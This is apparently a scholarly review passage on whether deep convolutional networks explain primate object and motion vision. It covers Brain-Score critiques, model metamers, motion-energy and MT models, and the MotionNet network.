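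A network can share texture-like features with the brain without grouping textures as people do. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, computed G for 5,640 photographs of textures that people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped" and "bumpy". They grouped the photographs by the similarity of their G values and measured how much information the groups gave about the human classes. The best of 12 convolutional networks recovered about 2.7 of a possible 5.5 bits. How well a network did showed no clear relation to its Brain-Score results (r = −0.13 for the average score), though with only 12 networks a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.58 to reach significance. The classes are also based on words, which may divide textures differently from neurons in V4 or IT.

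### Few photographs and one kind of score

The spatial recordings yielded over 5,000 patches, but from only 28 photographs. Patches from the same photograph share its lighting, subject and background, so they are far from independent tests. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge the face-selective sites as a limitation, since ImageNet has no category for faces. They reply that many ImageNet photographs contain faces, that the neurons also responded to other objects, and that the same pattern appeared in three sets of recordings from object-selective neurons. The last reply is the strongest, but those recordings were scored with the same procedure. Storrs and colleagues had used representational similarity in people and found no relation, positive or negative, between accuracy and the match to IT.

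Malhotra and Bowers (2024) found that much of the networks' success at predicting IT responses to the Brain-Score pictures came from the backgrounds rather than the objects. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* makes a related claim about human brain waves, attributing their match with networks to the processing that separates a scene into parts. A network's Brain-Score rank may therefore depend partly on how it handles backgrounds. This is hard to reconcile with the view that reliance on backgrounds makes recent networks poor models, unless the backgrounds that drive IT differ from those that help with ImageNet.

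The ceiling near half the variance may not be fixed either. Gokce and colleagues kept the networks the same but varied the number of pictures used to fit the readout. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of that number, and the gains were larger than any from changing the networks' training. For the largest macaque data set, with responses to 22,248 pictures, the fitted curve levels off at a correlation above 0.9. Replacing the linear readout with a slightly more flexible one shared across animals raised the score on that data set from 0.80 to 0.85. The apparent limit of the networks was therefore partly due to a shortage of recordings. But more pictures would raise the scores of good and bad networks alike, so they would not by themselves restore the old link between a network's accuracy and how well it predicts IT.

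## Does predicting neurons explain vision?

A network could in principle predict every recording from inferior temporal cortex (IT) up to the noise ceiling, but it might still not explain how monkeys and people recognise objects.

1. Networks trained to recognise objects predict neural responses, and people's errors, better than any other kind of model.
2. The better a model predicts these data, the more its workings resemble those of the visual system.
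3. The network works as it does because of its training task, so the visual system probably works as it does because of a similar task.

Critics mostly accept that the networks predict neural responses well. They doubt that this means the networks work like the visual system, or that working in a similar way would mean they serve a similar purpose.

### What a benchmark cannot rule out

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) made the best-known version of the critics' case in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They object to how researchers test the networks. A benchmark such as Brain-Score uses pictures that differ in many ways at once and reduces the results to a single number. A controlled experiment changes one property of the picture, such as its texture, and keeps the rest constant, so that researchers can trace a change in the response to that property. Brain-Score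 does include behavioural data from a controlled study with 17 picture conditions, but it averages over the conditions, which hides the effect of each one.

A digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, though the two share no mechanism. To show that the same can happen with networks and brains, Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment by Marin Dujmović and others, who took the object pictures from the IT recordings that Brain-Score uses and added to each a small patch of pixels whose position indicated the object's category. A network trained on these pictures learned to use the patches. When the distances between patches mirrored the distances between categories in IT, the network's representational similarity to IT was about as high as that of networks pretrained on ImageNet. In unpublished follow-up work, adding patches also sharply improved predictions from a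 fitted readout, wherever the patches were.

This shows that a high score is possible without shared features, but not that ImageNet-trained networks get their scores the same way, since ordinary photographs have no planted patches. Natural photographs do contain other confounds, because an animal's shape and its fur nearly always occur together.

The critics borrow a standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that data support a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) applies this standard to vision, arguing that one network's advantage over another in predicting data is not even weak evidence that it uses the features people use, because the comparison does not seriously test that claim.

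### Two experiments from psychology

Bowers and colleagues list more than a dozen findings about human vision that networks fail to reproduce, of which texture bias is the best known. Two others concern how parts of an image fit together.

John Hummel and Brian Stankiewicz taught people to identify simple figures made of connected lines, then showed them two kinds of altered figure. In one, a single line moved so that it joined its neighbour from below instead of above. This changed few pixels but altered the relation between the lines. In the other, two lines moved, which changed more pixels but none of these relations. Across five experiments, people often mistook the second kind for the original but rarely mistook the first. Networks trained on the same figures mistook both kinds for the original, and still did so after training on the relations themselves.

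The other finding is uncrowding. A person looks at two short vertical lines, one above the other, and judges whether the upper one is shifted left or right. A square drawn around the lines makes this much harder. Adding more squares on either side makes it easier again, though not as easy as with no square. The usual explanation is that the visual system groups the squares together and processes them separately from the lines. A system that only pooled everything nearby would do worse with each added square. Standard networks do not show uncrowding. LAMINART, a hand-built model by Stephen Grossberg and colleagues with circuits for grouping, reproduces some of it.

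LAMINART cannot recognise photographs, so it cannot enter the Brain-Score ranking. The critics consider this exclusion a serious bias, because the networks are "the best models" only among models that accept photographs. A network's rank can also vary widely between sets of recordings. One small network scored 0.783 on one set of V1 recordings, which put it among the ten best, and 0.245 on another, which put it outside the top 110.

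### Images that match inside the network

The failures above came from tests of hypotheses that psychologists already had. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) looked for differences without choosing a property in advance. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same response at some stage of a network.

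To make one, the experimenters record the response A of every unit at the chosen stage to a photograph. They then start from random noise, with its own response A′, and repeatedly adjust the pixels to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.

The weights stay fixed, and the procedure runs for 24,000 steps. The experimenters kept an image only if it matched the photograph more closely than any of a million random pairs of pictures matched each other, and the network gave both the same label. Each later stage takes its input from the matched one, so the later stages match too. If the network discards the same information as people do, people should still recognise the object in the image.

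The experimenters used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, chair and truck. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer from one stage, for 300 milliseconds and then chose a category. They categorized about 89% of the ordinary photographs correctly. They also did well on metamers from early stages, but their accuracy fell with each later stage and came close to chance, about 6%, at the last ones. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. Accuracy fell in this way for all ten standard networks tested, including those ranked first, second and fourth at the time for predicting neural responses.

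Metamers from self-supervised networks were also hard to recognise, as were those from networks trained on pictures that reduce texture bias. Training on deliberately misleading images made the metamers much easier to recognise, though never as easy as photographs. Across 26 networks, the recognisability of a stage's metamers was only modestly related to how well that stage predicted responses in V4 or IT, and the relation was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

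Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers from standard networks, and what they could recognise closely tracked what people could. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from quirks of individual networks, not from anything recognition requires. People may have quirks of their own, but this cannot be checked in the same way because nobody can read out every neuron in a person's visual system. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to training and design greatly reduced the quirks, so a recognition system need not have them. *MAME*, a later method, uses people's judgements to guide the search for metamers.

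A defender can object that such images lie far outside anything the network or a monkey has seen, and that a model may be good within a limited range. This is reasonable for a model offered only as a predictor, but harder to maintain for one that supposedly discards the same information as the brain. Passing the test would still prove little, since a model that simply copied its input would pass.

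### What the defenders claim

Many replies to Bowers and colleagues accept the failures but dispute what follows from them. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* (2023), Golan, Taylor and colleagues argue that a network trained on ImageNet is one of many hypotheses that researchers can express as networks, so its failure counts against that combination of design, task and images. Drew Linsley and Thomas Serre give their preferred remedy in the title of their reply, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023). In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023), Felix Wichmann, Simon Kornblith and Robert Geirhos agree that some "best model" claims go too far, but blame the researchers who make them, not the networks.

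Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) had already given this position a philosophical basis in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*. They draw on Imre Lakatos, who argued that the core of a research programme often can't be directly falsified and that scientists should judge the programme by whether it keeps producing new insights. By that measure, they call modelling brains with networks "highly progressive". The neural harmoniser is an example in their favour, since a known difference between networks and people led to better predictions of IT.

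The danger is that a research programme can explain away any failure by promising a better network. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, their response to the commentaries, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues call the confidence that current networks are the most promising route a "faith-based prophecy". They say they do not want to abandon networks, and they list modified networks among the approaches worth pursuing. They object to dismissing models that explain grouping or part relations for being unable to process photographs.

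In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins start from a condition proposed by the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver, that a model explains a mechanism only if its parts and the dependencies between them correspond to those of the mechanism. Cao and Yamins add that the model must be described in enough detail to run, and that the mapping from model to brain should follow the same principles as the mapping from one animal's brain to another's. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) later turned this standard into a procedure. A network could meet the standard on photographs and still fail it on metamers, so the result depends on which stimuli are used.

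The second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience* adds an explanation of why a system is the way it is. Cao and Yamins hold that we understand a system when we know what its behaviour depends on, and that a brain's behaviour depends partly on the tasks evolution and development have fitted it for. Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs similarly propose that networks can help answer "why" questions about the brain. If a property of human vision appears in networks trained on one task but not in those trained on others, people may have that property because of the demands of that task.

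People find upside-down faces harder to recognise than upside-down objects of most other kinds. Galit Yovel and Naphtali Abudarham point out that networks show the effect too. But Bowers and colleagues note that in networks trained equally on individual faces and on birds of one species, inversion impairs recognition of both about equally. That suggests the effect comes from practice at telling similar things apart, not from anything special about faces. Most experiments on people find a larger effect for faces, even among experts on another category. Yovel replies that bird-watchers, too, are more expert at faces than at birds. The network results do not settle the question, but they suggest a rival explanation that experiments on people can test.

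Evolution also complicates the inference from task to purpose. Bowers and colleagues cite simulations in which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved virtual robots. Robots selected only for behaving differently from the others ended up walking further than robots selected for walking far. A system can therefore be good at something it was never selected for. If IT supports recognition well, it plausibly evolved for recognition, but a network that reproduces IT after training on recognition cannot establish that IT did.

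### Replacing one black box with another

Even a network with the right parts and the right task might be no easier to understand than the brain. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, a paper by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues that came out of a 2024 workshop in Paris, distinguishes two versions of this objection. One is that nobody understands how the network works, and the other is that nobody understands the mapping from its units to neurons, which a regression finds automatically. Progress on one need not help with the other. Colaço and colleagues also consider the question in their title badly posed, because the answer depends on which phenomenon one wants explained and on how accurately a model must represent causes to count as explaining it.

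Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, addressed the objection by examining how a network works internally. Several of them had earlier fitted this three-layer network end to end to the responses of salamander ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina, to natural films. Though trained only on those films, it also reproduced responses to eight classes of artificial stimuli.

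One of these was the omitted stimulus response. When a light flashes regularly, a ganglion cell fires in time with it. If a flash is missing, the cell fires a larger burst, at a delay that grows with the interval between flashes. An earlier theory held that bipolar cells, which send signals to the ganglion cells, oscillate in time with the flashes, but recordings from bipolar cells did not support this. Another theory combined ON cells, which respond to increases in light, with OFF cells, which respond to decreases. It reproduced the shift in when the burst began but not in when it peaked.

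Tanaka and colleagues first worked out how much each hidden unit contributed to the output. They raised the stimulus gradually from nothing to full strength and added up each unit's effect along the way. For an output that multiplies two inputs, 2 and 3, this method credits each with 3, which together make up the output of 6. The slopes at zero input would have credited neither. The first layer had 8 types of filter at 36 × 36 positions, or 10,368 units. Because the flash fills the whole visual field, all units of one type receive the same input, and the sum shrinks to eight terms:

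r(t) = Σ G_c(s) · (W_c ∗ s).

Here r(t) is the firing rate, W_c ∗ s is the response of filter type c to the stimulus s, and G_c(s) is its effective weight on the output for that stimulus.

Only three types mattered for the burst, one OFF and two ON. One ON type peaks early and is active only when flashes come quickly, while the other peaks later and is active at every rate. The burst therefore comes earlier after fast flashes, and slow flashes leave only the later peak. No earlier model had explained this shift. The explanation predicts that the retina needs two kinds of ON bipolar cell to produce the shift, which physiologists can test. For three other phenomena, the same method recovered mechanisms that already had experimental support.

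This counters the claim that fitting a network only replaces one system we don't understand with another. It is unclear how far this result extends. The retina is unusually well understood, the network was small, and its weights came from neural recordings instead of a task. A network that models IT has far more units, and there are few established mechanisms in IT to check its inner workings against. Tanaka and colleagues only express hope that the approach will extend to higher areas.

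### Tests both sides could accept

The retina study succeeded partly because it used the simple, controlled stimuli that the critics ask for. *MindSet* (2024) makes such tests easier to run on object-recognition networks by collecting stimuli from key psychological experiments in one toolbox. Controlled experiments can also support the networks. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023), who defend networks as a general framework for psychology, point to evidence that ImageNet-trained networks are sensitive to many of the edge properties that a classic theory of object recognition relies on. Bowers's group was surprised by this result and then replicated it. In work on how people perceive gloss, only the networks trained without labels made human-like errors. This result distinguished between training goals more clearly than neural prediction in IT usually has.

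Interventions can also test these models, provided their effects are large enough to interpret. Bradley Love and Robert Mok cite an experiment in which a network still named objects at above-chance rates after researchers replaced one layer's activity with values computed from brain scans. Bowers and colleagues answer that its accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one data set and from about 58% to under 2% in the other. They add that shape signals in the brain might be driving texture-like units in the network. Pictures designed to control V4 neurons are a stronger intervention, though Wang, Prince and colleagues concluded in 2026 that good prediction does not guarantee control. Researchers can also easily damage a network, and removing the right units from a model of the whole visual system should make it lose motion perception but not object recognition, as happened to the patient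 LM.

Predictions should also hold for stimuli unlike those used in training. Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam scanned people's brains as they looked at familiar and unfamiliar objects. The only good match was between early network layers and V1, for familiar objects. In a separate test, people judged how similar unfamiliar three-dimensional shapes were. The best network agreed with their judgements 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 87% for a Bayesian model that infers the shapes' structure.

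Metamers would allow a test of this kind on neurons. A photograph and its metamer produce nearly the same response at one stage of a network, so any readout fitted to that stage must predict that IT neurons will respond almost identically to both. An experimenter could check this by showing a monkey the two images and recording from its IT neurons.

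## What motion demands, and the models built by hand

A network that processes each frame of a film separately has no direction-selective units, since a photograph of a ball in mid-air looks the same whichever way the ball is travelling. Averaging its units over time doesn't help, because a film played backwards contains the same frames and gives the same average. A readout with separate weights for each frame helps little, because it adds up one term per frame and no term depends on two frames at once. Its output, averaged over all starting positions of a drifting pattern, is the same for both directions, whereas a typical MT neuron prefers one direction wherever the movement begins. A model of MT therefore needs units that combine several frames before a nonlinearity. Vision scientists built such units by hand long before anyone trained a deep network on video.

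### Motion as a slant in space and time

People see movement in a rapid series of still pictures. The usual explanation in the early 1980s was that the visual system picks out features in one frame, finds them again in the next, and divides the distance by the time. Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, argued that the visual system can often skip the matching. People see motion in a quick sequence of random noise patterns, where it is unclear what would count as a feature or which features match. Adelson and Bergen also cite an experiment by Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks in which a triangle could either move a long way and remain a triangle or move a short way and become a square. People saw it remain a triangle at slow rates but take the short path at fast rates, so fast motion perception evidently does not depend on recognising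 what moves.

Their alternative treats the film as a solid block with two dimensions of space and one of time. A vertical bar looks the same all the way up, so one can plot only its horizontal position against time. A stationary bar gives a strip parallel to the time axis, and a moving bar gives a strip that leans more the faster the bar moves. Detecting motion then means detecting a slant, much as V1 neurons detect the orientation of an edge in a still picture.

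A detector of this kind is a filter with weights for recent moments as well as for positions:

L(x, y, t) = Σ w(i, j, τ) · I(x + i, y + j, t − τ).

I is the brightness at each point of the film, w holds the weights, and the sum runs over the offsets i and j in space and the delay τ in time. Applying one such filter at every position and moment is called three-dimensional convolution, the basic operation of networks for video. A 7 by 7 filter has 49 weights, and extending it over five frames gives it 245.

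Spanning several frames does not by itself make a filter prefer one direction. Suppose its weights are a spatial profile multiplied by a time course, so that every position has the same time course. Adelson and Bergen show that this "separable" filter responds to a moving edge and ignores a still one, but responds equally to leftward and rightward motion. A standard identity shows how to build something better:

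cos 2π(kx − ωt) = cos 2πkx · cos 2πωt + sin 2πkx · sin 2πωt.

The left side describes stripes drifting to the right, with k cycles per degree of visual angle and ω cycles per second. Each product on the right side is a separable pattern that flickers in place. Adding the two gives rightward drift, and subtracting them gives leftward drift. A neuron could therefore become direction-selective by combining two inputs that are not, provided they differ in both position and timing. Adelson and Bergen preferred this scheme to one in which a neuron has a separately tailored time course for every point in its receptive field.

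Networks fitted to neurons learn similar filters. Trepka and colleagues trained a network with a single layer of 32 space-time filters to predict responses in MT and MST. After training, 10 of the filters resembled drifting Gabor patches. Others had on-off or rotating patterns, and many were sensitive to colour, which the textbook account of these areas leaves out.

### Motion energy

Take a grating of 2 cycles per degree that drifts at 4 cycles per second, or 4 Hz. Four cycles pass any given point each second, and each is half a degree wide, so the grating moves at

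4 Hz / 2 cycles per degree = 2 degrees per second.

A filter whose weights form a patch of drifting stripes responds strongly to a pattern of the same drifting stripes. But its output swings between positive and negative as light and dark stripes pass over the positive weights, even though the motion is steady. A black bar also produces the opposite output to a white bar moving in the same way.

The motion energy model removes the swing by adding a second filter, identical except that its stripes sit a quarter of a cycle further along:

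w₁ = G · cos 2π(kx − ωt),
w₂ = G · sin 2π(kx − ωt),

where G is a bell-shaped window that fades towards the edges of the patch and the ends of the time span. If the first filter's output at some moment is A cos φ, the second's is A sin φ, where φ depends on where the stripes are at that moment. The model squares both outputs and adds them:

E = A² cos²φ + A² sin²φ = A².

The result no longer depends on φ. With A = 1, the two outputs might be 1 and 0 at one moment and 0.71 and 0.71 an eighth of a cycle later, and their squares add to 1 both times. E also stays the same when black and white are swapped. Many complex cells in V1, which respond to an edge wherever it falls in their receptive field, behave this way.

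The last stage subtracts the leftward energy from the rightward energy. The difference is positive for rightward motion, negative for leftward motion, and zero for a pattern that stands still or flickers in place. Perception seems to involve a similar subtraction, since two equal gratings drifting in opposite directions look like a single flickering grating.

Motion energy depends on contrast and stripe width as well as speed. Doubling the contrast quadruples it, and a grating that moves at a filter's preferred speed may produce almost no response if its stripes are much finer than the filter prefers. Adelson and Bergen suggest that the visual system estimates velocity by comparing the responses of filters tuned to leftward, rightward and very slow motion. Changing the contrast alters all these responses but should leave the ratios between them nearly constant.

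The model also accounts for some illusions. *Motion Perception Human Psychophysics* (2013), a review chapter, lists the "fluted square wave" among them. This stimulus is a grating of hard-edged stripes with its strongest sine-wave component removed. When it moves to the right in steps of a quarter of a cycle, people see it move left. The strongest remaining component has stripes a third as wide, so each step moves it three-quarters of its cycle to the right, which looks the same as a quarter of a cycle to the left. Most of the motion energy is therefore leftward. A mechanism that matched the whole pattern from frame to frame would detect rightward motion.

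### The aperture problem

A V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the scene, and often the patch contains a single straight edge. Sliding the edge along its own length changes nothing inside the patch. The neuron can therefore register only the part of the motion at right angles to the edge, along what geometers call its normal. For an object moving at speed v in a direction θ away from the normal, this part is

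s = v cos θ.

If an object moves right at 4 degrees per second and the normal to one of its edges points 60 degrees above horizontal, up and to the right, then through a small patch that shows only that edge, the edge appears to move along its normal at 4 × 0.5 = 2 degrees per second. An object moving along the normal at 2 degrees per second, or straight up at about 2.3, would look the same through that patch.

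A second edge can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose its normal lies 60 degrees to the other side, so that it too appears to move at 2 degrees per second. Writing v_x for rightward and v_y for upward velocity, the two edges require

0.5 v_x + 0.87 v_y = 2,
0.5 v_x − 0.87 v_y = 2.

The only solution is v_x = 4 and v_y = 0. Vision scientists call this method the intersection of constraints. Averaging the two local motions would give the right direction but a speed of only 1 degree per second.

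In the standard account, direction-selective V1 cells measure local motion and MT combines their measurements. *Comparing the influence of stimulus size and contrast* (Wild and Treue, 2021) summarises this account before questioning it. MT receptive fields are roughly ten times as wide as those in V1, so they are more likely to cover several edges. But size alone is not enough, because a grating's motion stays ambiguous however much of it is visible.

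### Component cells, pattern cells and a two-stage model

Physiologists test for this combination with plaids, which are two gratings laid over each other. If one drifts 60 degrees above rightward and the other 60 degrees below at the same speed, people usually see a single pattern moving right. A cell that prefers rightward motion but responds only to the separate gratings will barely respond to this plaid. It will respond when the experimenter turns the plaid 60 degrees either way, because one grating then drifts right. Anthony Movshon and colleagues called such neurons component cells. A pattern cell with the same preference responds most when the plaid as a whole moves right. Every V1 neuron in their sample behaved like a component cell. In MT, about a third were component cells and another third were pattern cells.

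Simoncelli and Heeger (1998), in *A Model of Neuronal Responses in Visual Area MT*, showed how pattern cells could arise from V1 inputs. Both stages of their model take a weighted sum, set negative results to zero, square the rest, and divide by the activity of a pool of neurons. In the V1 stage the sums are the outputs L of space-time filters with 28 different orientations, and the response of neuron n is

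S_n = K⌊L_n⌋² / (Σ_m ⌊L_m⌋² + σ²),

where ⌊L⌋ is L when L is positive and zero otherwise, K sets the maximum response, and σ determines how much contrast the neuron needs to approach it. Doubling the contrast multiplies the numerator and the sum in the denominator by four, so at high contrast the response hardly changes. Averaging S over neighbouring positions gives the complex cells C_m. An MT neuron then computes

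Q_n = Σ_m p_nm C_m + α,

where α sets its resting activity, and passes Q_n through the same squaring and division.

The weights p_nm are what give each MT neuron its preferred velocity. Every grating contained in a pattern that moves with velocity (v_x, v_y) satisfies

ω = v_x k_x + v_y k_y,

where k_x and k_y are its horizontal and vertical spatial frequencies and ω is its temporal frequency. This is the equation of a plane. If an object moves right at 4 degrees per second, a component with k_x = 1 and k_y = 1.73 must drift at 4 Hz. This is the grating from the earlier example, with its stripes tilted. A model neuron that prefers this velocity receives positive weights from V1 cells tuned to gratings on the plane and negative weights from cells tuned to gratings far from it.

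Each neuron in the model responds most strongly to its preferred velocity and more weakly to nearby ones. A single grating activates a ridge of neurons, one for each velocity compatible with it. A plaid produces two ridges, and the response is highest where they cross, which is at the pattern's velocity. The model therefore represents this velocity in the activity of the whole population, without any single neuron solving the two equations above.

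Simoncelli and Heeger adjusted a handful of constants by hand and kept nearly all of them fixed across their simulations. The model reproduced plaid responses, several kinds of speed tuning, the nearly linear rise in firing as more dots move together, and the suppression caused by dots moving the opposite way. It did less well with dots that have no common direction. Most real MT neurons fire well above their resting rate in response to these dots, but the model's positive and negative weights cancel exactly, leaving no such increase. These comparisons mostly tested whether the model's curves had the right shapes, and many models with adjustable constants could pass them.

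*How MT cells analyze the motion of visual patterns* (Rust, Mante and colleagues, 2006) set a harder test by fitting a related model to individual neurons. The experimenters recorded each neuron's responses to random mixtures of six gratings, drawn from 12 directions and replaced every 160 milliseconds. The fitted model predicted the neuron's responses to single gratings and plaids, measured separately. Among 50 cells, pattern and component cells formed one continuous range instead of two groups. Cells nearer the pattern end of this range received excitation from V1 cells with a wider spread of preferred directions and stronger inhibition from cells preferring the opposite direction.

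Those stimuli varied in direction but not in spatial or temporal frequency, so they could not test the plane. *Compound Stimuli Reveal the Structure of Visual Motion Selectivity* varied all three and found that a tilted plane described the MT neurons best. The neurons' tuning for temporal frequency was much broader than in the 1998 model. Single gratings, the traditional stimulus, were not enough to show the planar organisation.

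### Gabor filters and natural films

In 2011 Shinji Nishimoto and Jack Gallant tested whether this account also holds for natural films. They recorded from 52 MT neurons in two macaques. Ordinary nature footage contains little motion, so they overlaid it with textured cubes, spheres and animal shapes that moved at random. They also cut to a new clip roughly every 350 milliseconds to imitate eye movements. They fitted the model to each neuron's responses to at least 20,000 frames, then tested it on a separate film of 2,000 frames, repeated 5 to 20 times.

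The model passes the film through 5,956 three-dimensional Gabor filters covering 12 directions, five spatial frequencies and six velocities at many positions. It takes the square root of each output, divides by the overall activity, and predicts the neuron's firing as a weighted sum. Only the weights differ between neurons. Squaring the outputs instead of taking the square root made the predictions worse.

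The predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.52 on average and captured 35% of the explainable variance. Similar models had reached about 40% in V1 and 30% in V2. In 15 neurons the researchers also tested the model on natural films without the added objects, and it did equally well. The score cannot be compared directly with that of HMO, the 2014 object model, because the Gabor model had to predict how firing changed from moment to moment, whereas HMO predicted one averaged response per picture.

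The fitted weights mostly supported Simoncelli and Heeger's model. On average, 59% of a neuron's excitatory tuning lay near its best-fitting plane, compared with 36% for simulated neurons with random weights, and inhibitory tuning tended to lie away from the plane. The 1998 model also implies that a pattern cell should respond to a still texture whose stripes run parallel to the cell's preferred direction, because such a texture lies on the plane at zero temporal frequency. Most of the recorded neurons were insensitive to these textures, so their tuning covered only part of the plane.

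Because each filter has its own weight at each position, the Gabor model can describe a neuron whose preferred direction varies across its receptive field. Richert, Albright and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Complex Structure of Receptive Fields in the Middle Temporal Area*, found that nearly half the MT neurons they sampled departed significantly from the usual description of one preferred direction in one region. In many, the preferred direction changed with the location of the stimulus, and some receptive fields had several peaks with gaps between them. The factorised readout that Trepka and colleagues used cannot capture the change in direction, because it applies the same feature weights at every position.

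The 45 neurons in the largest data set before that of Trepka and colleagues came from this experiment. The Gabor model also remained a benchmark. It combines fixed features with a fitted readout, as a task-optimised network does, so researchers can replace the filter bank with a trained network and compare the two scores. On the newer recordings, the Gabor model was a solid baseline, though not the best model.

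### Starting conditions compared with objects

The hand-built models available for comparison with the object networks of 2014 were weak. In MT, a hand-built model already explained about a third of the explainable variance, and its parts had a clear meaning. A trained network therefore had less room to improve on it.

Researchers also did not agree on which task to train a network to do. Besides direction and speed, MT neurons respond to binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that signals depth, and many respond to motion towards or away from the viewer. Damage to MT also makes it harder to follow a moving object smoothly with the eyes. One could reasonably train a network to estimate velocity, track objects, judge depth or work out the observer's own movement.

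MT's role in a task can change with training. Wild and Treue describe an experiment in which Liu and Pack trained monkeys for several weeks to report the direction of a drifting grating. Temporarily inactivating MT then had little effect on their performance, although MT neurons were tuned to the gratings and their activity tracked the monkeys' choices. After the monkeys had trained on moving dots for several weeks, inactivating MT impaired both the dot task and the grating task. Good tuning for a stimulus is therefore weak evidence that the animal uses the area to judge it.

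Labels for motion are also harder to obtain. A crowd worker can name the dog in a photograph in a second or two, but cannot write down the velocity of every point in a film. Recordings from MT were also scarce, because the area lies deep in a fold of the cortex called the superior temporal sulcus, while the electrode arrays that supplied most of the V4 and IT data sit near the surface. Trepka and colleagues reached MT with a long version of the Neuropixels probe, which has 384 recording contacts along a thin shaft.

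Before such probes existed, Rezai, Jentsch and Tripp (2016), in *A Rich Source of Labels for Deep Network Models*, proposed a substitute. They built a model that produces approximate MT firing rates for any film, so that researchers could generate as many training examples as they liked. Standard computer-vision algorithms first estimate the velocity, disparity and contrast at each point, and the user marks which regions the animal is attending to. For each simulated neuron, the model then multiplies four tuning functions:

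t(x, y) = g_speed · g_direction · g_disparity · g_gain,

where g_gain depends on contrast and attention. It sums t over a receptive field with excitatory and inhibitory parts and converts the total into a firing rate. The neurons' preferred speeds, tuning widths and other parameters come from fourteen distributions that the authors estimated from published recordings. In their tests it approximated several MT phenomena more closely than earlier models had.

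A network trained on these labels can learn only what physiologists had already measured, mostly with gratings, bars and dots, and any mistake in the model becomes part of the training data. Like any network fitted to neural data, it could not show which task shaped MT, even if the fit succeeded. Rezai and colleagues instead intended the model for testing how the neurons' tuning affects performance on visual tasks. Because every tuning property is adjustable, a researcher can, for instance, widen the neurons' direction tuning, train a network on the altered responses, and see whether it gets worse at a task.

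## Networks trained to estimate image velocity

The simplest guess about MT is that it estimates the speed and direction of motion in each part of the image. Training a network to do the same requires velocity labels, which are easy to supply for artificial films because a programmer who slides a photograph behind a small window knows its exact velocity. Researchers can then compare the trained network's units with neurons and its errors with people's.

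### MotionNet

In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) trained a deliberately small network, MotionNet, to estimate image velocity. They cut patches of 32 by 32 pixels from 200 grey-scale photographs and moved each patch for six frames in one of eight directions at one of eight speeds, from 0.8 to 3.8 pixels per frame, making 1,000 films for each of the 64 combinations.

The network has one layer of 128 filters between the film and the output units. Each filter covers 6 by 6 pixels and all six frames, and starts as random noise. Each of the 64 output units represents one combination of direction and speed and takes a weighted sum of the filter outputs. The most active unit gives the network's answer. Rideaux and Welchman call the filters V1 units and the output units MT units. After training, the network picked the right combination for about 80% of new films, compared with 1.6%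 for guessing, and for about 50% of clips from a realistic film of a drive through a city.

The V1 units came to resemble drifting Gabor patches. Tested with plaids, they behaved like component cells and the MT units like pattern cells.

Some of the other results come from experiments that can be done on a network but not on an animal. In mouse V1, more neurons prefer up, down, left or right than prefer diagonal directions. Gravity and level ground make such movements common, which might explain the preference, but MotionNet developed it from films in which all eight directions were equally frequent. When Rideaux and Welchman rotated the photographs by 45 degrees and trained a new network, its V1 units preferred diagonal motion. Training on round dots produced no preference, and stretching the dots vertically and horizontally brought it back. The network's preference therefore came from the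 orientation of edges in the photographs, not from how things moved.

MotionNet also makes some of the same mistakes as people. The diagonal stripes on a barber pole move sideways but seem to climb. The network estimated upward motion too, though this depended on the pole's width. Its V1 units at the centre of the pole signalled motion at right angles to the stripes, while those at the edges signalled motion along the edges. Pooling these signals produced the upward estimate.

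In another illusion, one grating of a plaid moves while the other stays still, and people see the pattern slide along the stripes of the still grating. In the network, the still grating drives V1 units tuned to both directions perpendicular to its stripes. These units suppress the MT units tuned to the same two directions, so the MT response favors motion along the stripes. Suppression was important in MotionNet more generally. In the model of Rust and colleagues, an MT cell receives its strongest excitation from V1 cells that share its preferred direction. In MotionNet, a V1 unit's preferred direction better predicted which MT units it inhibited most than which it excited most.

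The network also led to a new finding about neurons. Its MT units for fast motion had narrower direction tuning than those for slow motion, because slow films moving in different directions look more alike. Rideaux and Welchman then analyzed published recordings from 48 macaque MT neurons and found the same relation, though weaker (r = −0.45).

### Why faint patterns seem slow

A low-contrast grating appears to move more slowly than a high-contrast one. The usual explanation is Bayesian:

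P(velocity | image) ∝ P(image | velocity) × P(velocity).

If the brain assumes that most things are still or slow, the last term favours low speeds, and it has more influence on the estimate when the image gives weak evidence. MotionNet made the same error even though all speeds were equally common in its training data.

MotionNet estimated lower speeds at low contrast because of the offsets that its units add to their weighted sums. These offsets favoured slow-tuned units, and lowering the contrast shrinks the weighted sum but not the offset. For example, if a fast-tuned unit has a sum of 10 and no offset, and a slow-tuned unit has a sum of 8 and an offset of 0.5, the fast unit responds more strongly at full contrast, by 10 to 8.5. At a tenth of the contrast, the slow unit responds more strongly, by 1.3 to 1.

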